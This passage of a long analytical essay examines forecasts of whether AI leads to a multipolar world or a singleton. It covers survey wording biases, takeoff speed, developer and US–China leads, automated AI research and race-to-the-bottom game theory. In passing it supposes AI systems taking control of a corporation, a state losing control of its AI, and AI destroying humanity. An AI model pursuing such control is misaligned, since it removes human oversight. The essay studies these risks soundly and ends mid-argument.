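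The point about scoring is a good reason to add a question about the panel, but not to drop the direct question. If an expert says that half the panel will choose "rapid", we can't tell why from that number alone. She may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognize it, or she may have a completely different view of AI and think that panellists answer at random. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probabilities and then adding one or two questions about the panel. In a later wave, described in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. That still depends on the panel's judgement, but the answer is the probability of a definite event.

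### The list of alternatives

People also tend to give an event a different probability when the number of alternatives listed beside it changes, which psychologists call partition dependence. Unlike the effects above, this is a bias. Anna gave three correct answers to three different questions, but a person who gives the same event 50% on a short list and 30% on a long one is being inconsistent.

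In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, such as problems with the battery or the fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". They asked how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14% because people largely failed to notice what was missing. The researchers also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important.

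Bouchard made a related complaint about LEAP's list. Even the slowest of its three scenarios had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers, so an expert who expected less progress than that had no scenario that matched her view. A member of the LEAP team replied that the wording "best matching" also covers slower worlds. That is logically right, but participants in the car study also had a catch-all branch, "all other problems", and still underused it.

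#### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation. People attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

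If we unpack A into parts that are together equivalent to A, the parts usually have more support in total than A had: s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). So a hypothesis seems more likely when it is unpacked, and less likely when its rival is. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. But their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

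Suppose a forecaster gives "multipolar" a support of 3 and "singleton" a support of 2. Her probability of a multipolar world is 3/5, or 60%. If we replace "singleton" with "a dominant state, a dominant company or a dominant AI", and she gives each of these a support of 1, her probability falls to 3/6, or 50%, even though she has no new information.

The formula also implies that answers to a two-way question add up to 100%, since P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1, and the experiments support this. The bias is therefore hard to spot in a yes-or-no forecast, because the two numbers add up as they should. Tversky and Koehler found less bias when people judged frequencies ("how many out of a hundred?") than when they judged probabilities. It's unclear how much asking for frequencies helps with an event that can only happen once.

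#### An even split as a starting point

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked about the same event in two ways, changing only the grammar of the question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two cases, hotter or not. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and splits the probability evenly among the cases would answer 50% to the first wording and 14% to the second.

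The Sunday question and two similar ones, about a lacrosse league and share prices, had 94 participants in all. Of those who got the many-way wording, 49% gave the answer that comes from dividing the probability evenly among the many possibilities, compared with 19% of those who got the two-way wording.

The many-way wording does not always make people give lower numbers. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this by asking 42 people for the chance that the warmest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an even split over days gives 71%, which is above 50%. The seven-day wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

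The effect persisted when people had some relevant evidence. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a woman applying for a job at a company that would make offers to one applicant in ten. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% when the wording suggested "offer or no offer" and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

Those studies used small groups of students. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of them with 603 American adults.

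| Question | Even share, two-way / many-way | Median answer, two-way / many-way | Mean answer, two-way / many-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday hottest | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% | 32% / 27% |
| Lacrosse team wins | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 28% / 25% |
| IBM shares rise most | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 20% / 18% |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 57% / 67% |
| K.T. gets an offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 48% |

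All five pairs of answers differ in the predicted direction, but the difference for IBM could easily be chance, and the one for lacrosse is borderline. The effects were generally weaker than in 2003. The result for a bet also failed to replicate. In the original study, 23% of people turned down a guaranteed $10 for a chance of $50 on a share price under the two-way wording, but only 11% did under the many-way wording. Ding and Feldman found the reverse, with 21% under the two-way wording and 24% under the many-way wording, although their participants chose hypothetically and the original ones had a chance of being paid. So partition dependence seems to be real, but its size varies a lot between questions.

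Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the bias shrinks as people know more about a subject, but that even leading decision analysts, who elicit probabilities professionally, show it. Letting people give a range doesn't remove the bias either. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper limits of people's ranges also depended on how the possibilities were divided up.

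#### How much could this move a forecast?

Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an even split and then don't adjust it enough. A crude version of this is a weighted average:

stated probability = w × even share + (1 − w) × considered belief.

The replication gives a rough idea of how large w might be. For K.T., the even shares were 40 points apart and the mean answers 12 points apart, so w was about 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.47 for the weekday question and 0.04 for IBM.

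In CFR's question about the frontier landscape in 2035, three of the five named outcomes have more than one leading power, so an even split would give 60% to a multipolar world in the broad sense. If another survey listed "a multipolar world" beside a dominant state, a dominant company, a dominant AI and a world government, its even share would be 20%. These shares are 40 points apart, so the choice of list would move the answer by between 0.04 × 40 and 0.47 × 40 points, or about 2 to 19. This range is rough because it relies on questions about weather and job offers, but it suggests that partition dependence matters and can't by itself take a forecaster from 10% to 67%.

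#### Do the published forecasts show it?

The forecast on Metaculus' two-way question about a singleton was exactly 50% with 51 forecasters and still 50% with 54. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) offered five scenarios named by Aaronson, a computer scientist, ranging from "AI-Fizzle", where progress stalls, to "Paperclipalypse", where AI destroys humanity. The 220 forecasters gave them 12%, 27%, 23%, 20% and 18%. Both sets of answers are close to an even split (50% each for two options, 20% each for five), as partition dependence predicts.

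The numbers could also be close to even splits without partition dependence. The five worlds mostly differ in how well things go, and several of them could be either multipolar or a singleton, so the two questions don't measure the probability of the same event. Pooling can also produce an even split. If five equally large groups were each certain of a different scenario, the average would be 20% for every scenario, even though nobody had split their probability evenly. Something like this seems to have happened on the two-way question, where the 50% fell between two groups with opposite expectations. The figure for that question later fell to 33% with the same two alternatives, so the list can't fully explain the earlier 50%.

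It would be easy to test directly how much the list of alternatives changes the estimate. Researchers could show a random half of the forecasters two outcomes and the other half five that cover the same possibilities, then compare the total probability each group gives to the multipolar outcomes.

### One forecaster, three wordings

Suppose that Dana has no such bias and has fixed beliefs about 2050:

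| World in 2050 | Dana's probability |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI hasn't arrived | 20% |
| It has arrived, and one state, company or AI dominates | 20% |
| It has arrived, and several powers keep to a binding treaty that leaves them independent in other ways | 15% |
| It has arrived, and two to four powers compete without common rules | 25% |
| It has arrived, and five or more powers compete without common rules | 20% |

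Three surveys now ask her about a multipolar future.

| Question | Calculation | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If transformative AI arrives by 2050, will the world then be multipolar, as opposed to a singleton? | (15 + 25 + 20) ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Will several powers have transformative AI in 2050 and compete without common rules? | 25 + 20 | 45% |
| Will at least five powers have transformative AI in 2050 and compete without common rules? | 20 | 20% |

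The first question resembles the one on Metaculus, and the third uses CFR's threshold for "genuine multipolarity". Dana's answers are 55 points apart, almost as far apart as the lowest and highest published figures, which are the Longterm Wiki's 10% and the 67% implied by Metaculus. So people who agreed about the future could produce almost the whole published range by answering different questions. Some of the range probably reflects real disagreement, though, since forecasters who saw the same question on Metaculus also gave very different answers.

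A reader can use Dana's first table to work out her 75%, the 45% and the 20%, along with the answers to questions that no survey has included. Knowing only the 75% isn't enough to work out the other two figures. This is a strong argument for asking people to spread 100% over a list of specific outcomes, even though the list may pull them towards an even split.

### What a well-posed question must fix

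For a probability of a multipolar future to be comparable with anybody else's, the question has to settle the following:

- Who the actors are. "Two" may mean two countries, and those countries may contain a dozen companies.
- How many actors there must be, and how close to the frontier. The frontier may be today's or the one that exists on the date in question.
- Whether dominance means having a decisive strategic advantage or actually using it.
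- Where a treaty world belongs, and whether a treaty that the parties ignore counts.
- The date, and whether the world has to be multipolar on that day or throughout the period before it.
- Whether to assume that transformative AI has arrived and, if so, by when.
- What kind of number to give. In its questionnaire, CFR carefully described a binding AI treaty with verification beyond voluntary reporting, and then had people choose from five labels between "very unlikely" and "very likely". One person's "likely" may be 60% and another's 85%.
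- The full list of alternatives, which should cover every possibility without overlapping. Since no list is neutral, it's best to give different lists to randomly chosen groups.
- Who decides what happened. A panel's majority vote would do, provided that forecasters give their own probability separately from their guess about the vote.

One could follow most of this advice by asking, "Suppose that transformative AI has arrived by the end of 2050. What is your probability that, on December 31, 2050, at least two governments, companies or AI systems that don't answer to each other can build frontier AI, none of them dominates the rest, and they aren't all complying with a treaty that limits their AI?" Dana would answer 45 ÷ 80, or 56%, which differs from all three of her earlier numbers.

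## Will one developer or country pull decisively ahead?

Metaculus forecasters gave very different probabilities of a singleton in answer to the same question. They presumably disagree about the world, most likely about whether one developer or country can get so far ahead that the rest can no longer resist it. That depends on how fast AI improves after it reaches roughly human ability and how quickly others can copy the leader.

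### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the answer depends mostly on the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get an overwhelming lead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome, because leads in past technology races were about that long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States put a person into space one month after the Soviet Union.

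Two projects' takeoffs can also overlap without the projects ending up equally capable. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human ability to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence 12 months after it reaches human ability, but its rival's AI doesn't start doing most of the work of improving itself until month 15.

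If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader *m* months ahead is 2^(m/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 4 | 256 | 17 million |

Depending on how fast AI progresses, a six-month lead could mean having 1.4 times a rival's capability or 64 times. Capability has no agreed unit, but we can treat it here as the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do in a day. It's unclear how large a multiple would be decisive. A multiple of 1.4 surely wouldn't be, and even 64 might not be enough against a state with nuclear weapons.

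A large gap in capability may not last long, either. Suppose that capability doubles yearly, then monthly for one year, then yearly again, and that the follower goes through the same phases six months after the leader. The leader is 64 times as capable as the follower between months 6 and 12 of its fast phase, but only 1.4 times as capable by month 18. A leader who wanted to dominate everyone else would have to act while the gap was large, or use that time to stop the follower from catching up.

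### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson has argued against this picture since 2008. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own improvements, so no single breakthrough could make a project better at everything. To pull decisively ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than all its competitors combined. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but that helps the competitors too. And a project that keeps its innovations secret gives up the money it could have made by selling them.

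Hanson bases this on the history of innovation, which he says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* consists mostly of small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) puts the probability of a sudden local takeover at "much less than one percent", because technologies rarely advance in big jumps, improve abilities broadly or stay secret within one project, and this one would have to do all three. That figure shouldn't be compared with Metaculus's, because it also requires that the AI becomes an agent, its goals change radically as it grows, and its owners don't notice.

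Part of Hanson's objection is now out of date. He had in mind a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, but the leading projects are no longer small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI companies are spending more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

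In Grace's reading group in 2014, Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output after becoming 10,000 times as productive. A company that spends $100 billion would reach the same output after becoming only 100 times as productive. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

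The part about leaks has held up better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that does expect a very fast takeoff, says the big American and Chinese companies are within a year or so of each other because everyone constantly steals everyone else's algorithms. Large language models also haven't depended on one secret insight. In *Foom Update*, Hanson notes that they came from relatively simple architectures, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. Rivals can therefore learn how to build them, but need a lot of money to do so.

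### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that domination is possible even in a slow takeoff, though many people infer the opposite from Hanson's argument. By a soft takeoff, he means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate others during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common.

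A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in the argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which is a three-year lead. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

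Whether the leader can hoard that many ideas depends on where they come from. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the lead in time stays the same, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, its rivals can use those ideas too, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

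Kokotajlo still thought that a decisive lead was possible if progress were uneven. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to gain such a lead. A reader added that spying and leaking might not speed up as much as AI research, so secrets would last longer relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had missed.

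The key measure is therefore the share of progress that the leader makes on its own and keeps to itself. A company whose AI systems do nearly all its research, and which publishes none of it, could keep extending its lead.

It also matters whether the leader is a company or a country. Christiano thought it quite possible that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. He thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated. Kokotajlo replied that he pictured a corporation taking over the American government from inside, not going to war with it. The corporation would use better technology than anyone else's for lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of it.

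### Can AI speed up its own development?

All this depends on whether AI progress will accelerate. New chips and data centres take years to build, so the fastest route would be through software, with AI systems finding better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software gives a developer twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. But the easy improvements run out, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

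Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, for example, *r* is 2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

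| Returns to research effort, *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | Never happens |
| 1 | 100% | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 89% | About a millionfold (20 doublings) |
| 1.9 | 72% | About 130-fold (7 doublings) |

The table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and that they never have to wait for computing power.

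Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. To reach that speed with an *r* of 1.9, software would have to become 130 times as efficient, which seems possible. With an *r* of 1.2, it would have to become a million times as efficient, and it might well hit a limit before that.

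Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The two papers aren't independent, since Tom Davidson of Forethought is one of Chan's co-authors. Chan's other co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The data behind these estimates are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, because existing studies use flawed data and models. For example, counting published papers on language models as a measure of research effort leaves out ideas that came from other parts of AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes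 that help more at larger scales. If so, a million AI researchers with no extra chips might make much less progress than past trends suggest.

#### Will computing power hold it back?

Researchers must test their ideas, which takes computing power. If a developer has a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of those researchers may be waiting to run experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In the baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so computing power wouldn't prevent an acceleration. But it could if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, which need more computing power with every generation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Experiments on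 small models may reveal little about what works on the largest ones, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases.

The AI Futures Project accounts for the bottleneck and still finds a large acceleration. In its model, a workforce a thousand times larger, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth more than twelve years of progress at the old pace.

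#### The evidence from 2026

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. At Anthropic, they wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who collected these figures, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

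Having AI write 80% of the code doesn't make research five times as fast, because people still have to do the rest and experiments take as long as before. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains haven't reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close.

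Experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In late 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is only one benchmark, but the institute chose it because it might indicate self-improvement.

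Faster AI research doesn't by itself produce a single winner. If five companies automate their research in the same month, they may all speed up together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", in which any actor that automates AI research with even a small lead can make that lead insurmountable. This follows only if the leader's discoveries stay private and its rivals can't get enough chips to catch up.

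### What helps followers, and what helps the leader

A follower can modify an open-weight model instead of inventing everything itself. Companies also hire each other's researchers and ask them about technical secrets. In a scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), competitors learn the secrets of a breakthrough by poaching staff, and one of them matches it four months later. A developer could try to stop this with much stricter security, but the AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones.

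Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a large number of answers from a rival's model. This costs far less than working everything out from scratch. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company whose models are a target, accuses Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation helps a developer stay close behind a rival, but it's hard to overtake the rival this way, and it doesn't work on models that outsiders can't use.

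Falling costs let followers build last year's best model for less money, but the leader can use the same savings to build a better one. Lower costs would bring more developers to the frontier only if the frontier slowed down, as it does in Özcan and colleagues' "Plateau" scenario, where developers run out of good data and small, cheap models spread everywhere.

The spread of ideas also makes chips more important. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He expects more developers near the frontier in that case, and a lower probability of a singleton, because a single company is more likely to find a crucial algorithm than to own most of the world's chips.

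Chips and the money to buy them concentrate AI capability today. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese developers get around the restrictions mainly by smuggling chips in and by using chips in other countries. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote use, but by May the Senate hadn't passed the bill.

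Finally, a leader can keep its best models private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. One partner, Firefox, then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as it had in an average month of 2025. A developer that wanted to attack computers could have used the same model to find such bugs before anyone fixed them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their new systems internally first, so a lot of research could be automated without outsiders knowing.

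### Close on benchmarks, far behind on chips

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's Arena score, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed 2.0 | 39 points |
| Top AI models, in the 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Share of the world's advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Largest single project's share, forecast for 2026–27 | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
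| Computing power of chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 100 | 4 | 25 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

The Arena scores, model counts and investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimated the chip shares, and Anthropic cites the comparison of Nvidia and Huawei.

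Arena scores come from people who see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. A lead of 39 points means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of at least 85%. (Rogelberg gives the current gap as 2.7%, but the scale has no natural zero, so the percentage doesn't mean much.) The measure probably understates the lead on difficult work, because two models can write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions even if only one can carry out a week-long research task.

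Anthropic estimates that the United States leads China by "at least several months". The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is at least as large as the gap between the two countries' best models. Both gaps would be larger if we counted the models that American companies haven't released.

China has a fifth of the chips but is only months behind, partly because distillation and leaked ideas let a follower reach a given level with less computing power than the leader used. American chips are also spread over many companies, which use many of them to serve customers. In 2024, Google had roughly 15% of the world's advanced chips and OpenAI had 5–10%. The AI Futures Project expects China to put two thirds of its chips into one national project, which would then compete with an American project less than twice its size.

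A large advantage in chips can also amount to a short lead in time. If a year of progress is worth as much as having ten times the computing power, a fivefold advantage is worth about eight months and a twofold advantage less than four. So an estimate of a five-to-one ratio in chips and an estimate of a lead of a few months can both be right.

The benchmark gap describes the models people can use now. The chip gap is a better guide to what happens if AI takes over AI research, because chips would then determine how many AI researchers and experiments each side can run. Huawei's 4% exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy, rent or smuggle, but it does suggest that China can't soon replace those chips with its own. The roadmaps imply that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

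### Will America keep its lead?

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States will pull decisively ahead, at least for the next few years. In its scenario, China steals both algorithms and model weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite catches up. The group considers its assumptions generous to China, because they include poor enforcement of the export controls, a Chinese national project that starts in 2026, and American companies that barely pool their chips. Even if China had two to four times as many good researchers, the advantage would matter very little once AI had multiplied the research workforce by a thousand.

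This case depends heavily on timing. China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls strictly. China also has an advantage in energy, which matters more as chips become less scarce. The group therefore accepts that China would be in a strong position if a takeoff happened in the 2030s. The case also leaves out a war over Taiwan, where nearly all the best chips are made.

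Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and all the leading developers are American. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may even have the advantage in practice, because it adopts AI faster across its economy and army.

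Anthropic has a stake in this question because it competes with the Chinese developers, and the policies it recommends would hurt them. It also chose scenarios in which the outcome depends on doing what it recommends. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. By the rough conversion above, that would be worth a little over a year, so the lower end of its range of 12 to 24 months is at least plausible. Its facts about smuggling and chip production are easier to check than its forecast.

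Neither scenario describes a singleton. In the first, several American companies still compete, and China gets equivalent models in 2029 or 2030. But the effect of a 24-month lead depends on how fast capability doubles, as the earlier table shows. If it doubles yearly, the lead is a factor of four, and China remains a serious rival. If it doubles monthly, the lead is a factor of 17 million, and the American government or the leading company could probably do whatever it liked. Anthropic's first scenario could therefore lead to either a multipolar world or one dominated by a single actor.

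Those who expect diffusion put more weight on the benchmark gap and on the history of technology. Kokotajlo describes, but disagrees with, the view that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will form against it. Wu adds that defence requires less than conquest. A breakthrough also takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, for example, but the first bomb exploded in 1945. During such a delay, rivals need only find something that stops the leader from dominating them. The "replacement doctrine" is the stronger view that AI will take over many human tasks without ever producing a weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others.

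People may also spread AI capability by moving between countries. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. 54% of CFR's respondents expect frontier capabilities to be diffuse by 2035.

The diffusion argument is convincing for today's AI and for as long as progress continues at roughly its present speed. It is much weaker if AI research becomes automated, because a leader whose own systems make most of its discoveries loses less through published papers and departing staff. Coalitions also take time to form, and an alliance that needs a year to agree on a response is no help against a rival that can pull decisively ahead in six months.

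### What this does to the probability

To see how much these disagreements matter, suppose three people each estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, in which capability doubles every month or two for at least several months. Each also estimates the probability that one actor ends up dominating the others, with and without such a takeoff. The numbers are made up, but each person holds a recognizable view.

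| Forecaster | Fast takeoff | Domination if fast | Domination if slow | Domination overall | Nobody dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 82% |
| Farid | 70% | 50% | 10% | 38% | 62% |
| Gita | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% | 34% |

Eva expects something to hold AI research back, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments. Farid expects the feedback to speed up AI research, and thinks rivals have an even chance of keeping up or defending themselves. Gita agrees with him about speed but accepts the dominance doctrine. Hanson's figure in the last column would presumably be higher than Eva's, because he doubts both that progress will be so fast and that fast progress would lead to domination.

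The AI Futures Project's view of takeoff speed is close to Farid's or Gita's, but its forecast that America stays ahead doesn't settle what America would do with the lead. Anthropic's scenarios mostly affect the column that gives the probability of domination if takeoff is fast. A two-year lead would raise that probability a lot, and near parity would lower it. The size of the lead would matter much less in a slow takeoff.

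The three forecasters put the chance of domination at between 18% and 66%, which covers most of the 17–74% range that Metaculus displayed in early 2025. Different beliefs about takeoff speed and the value of a lead could therefore explain most of that disagreement, even if people agreed about everything else. Eva's 82%, Farid's 62% and Gita's 34% are upper limits on the chance of a multipolar future, because rivals who stay level might still agree to binding restrictions, for example on computing power.

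## Can rivals agree to limit the competition?

Eva, Farid and Gita estimated only whether one actor would dominate, not whether rivals would agree to binding limits if nobody did. Farid gives a 62% chance that nobody dominates. If he thinks rivals in that position have a 10% chance of making and keeping an agreement, his probability of a multipolar future is 0.62 × 0.9, or 56%. If he thinks the chance is 60%, that probability falls to 25%.

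Optimists about coordination therefore give *low* probabilities of a multipolar future, and pessimists give high ones. The two groups differ more on this assumption than on any other, and a simple game helps clarify the disagreement.

### A game with two players

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the American payoffs, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

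| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. For the United States, restraint then has an average value of 4*p*, and racing has an average value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. At 60%, racing is better, with a value of 2.6 compared with 2.4 for restraint. At 70%, restraint is better, with a value of 2.8 compared with 2.7 for racing. Both countries would rather restrain themselves together than race together, but they will race if neither trusts the other enough.

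If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Trust can't solve this second game, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because the Americans would do better by racing even if they were certain that China would restrain itself. China reasons in the same way, so both race and each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

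People disagree about the facts behind each payoff. Those who think racing is very dangerous would lower the 2 for mutual racing. If it were 1, holding back in the original game would require only 50% trust that the rival will too. They would also lower the 3 or the 5 for racing alone, because a state can lose control of its own AI even if its rival holds back.

The value of winning affects the 3 or the 5, as well as the 0 for finishing second. A state that expects the winner to dominate it will set the payoff for finishing second very low. If finishing second meant buying excellent AI from the winner a year later, 1 might be a fairer payoff than 0, and the required trust would again fall to 50%.

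Finally, the temptation to cheat depends on whether the other side would notice in time. Suppose that secret racing is worth 5 if it succeeds and 2 if the rival finds out and starts racing too. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, cheating is worth 4 on average, the same as restraint. With a two-in-three chance, it's worth 3, which restores the original game. Better inspections can therefore turn a situation where cooperation is hopeless into one where it depends on trust. In a very fast takeoff, though, discovery after six months might be too late to matter.

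### What happens when nobody can agree

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

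A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it was already going to win one time in *n*, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

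*s* = µ / (*en*).

Nobody can then do better by changing *s*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. For µ = 1, the next table gives the results of this formula and of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams.

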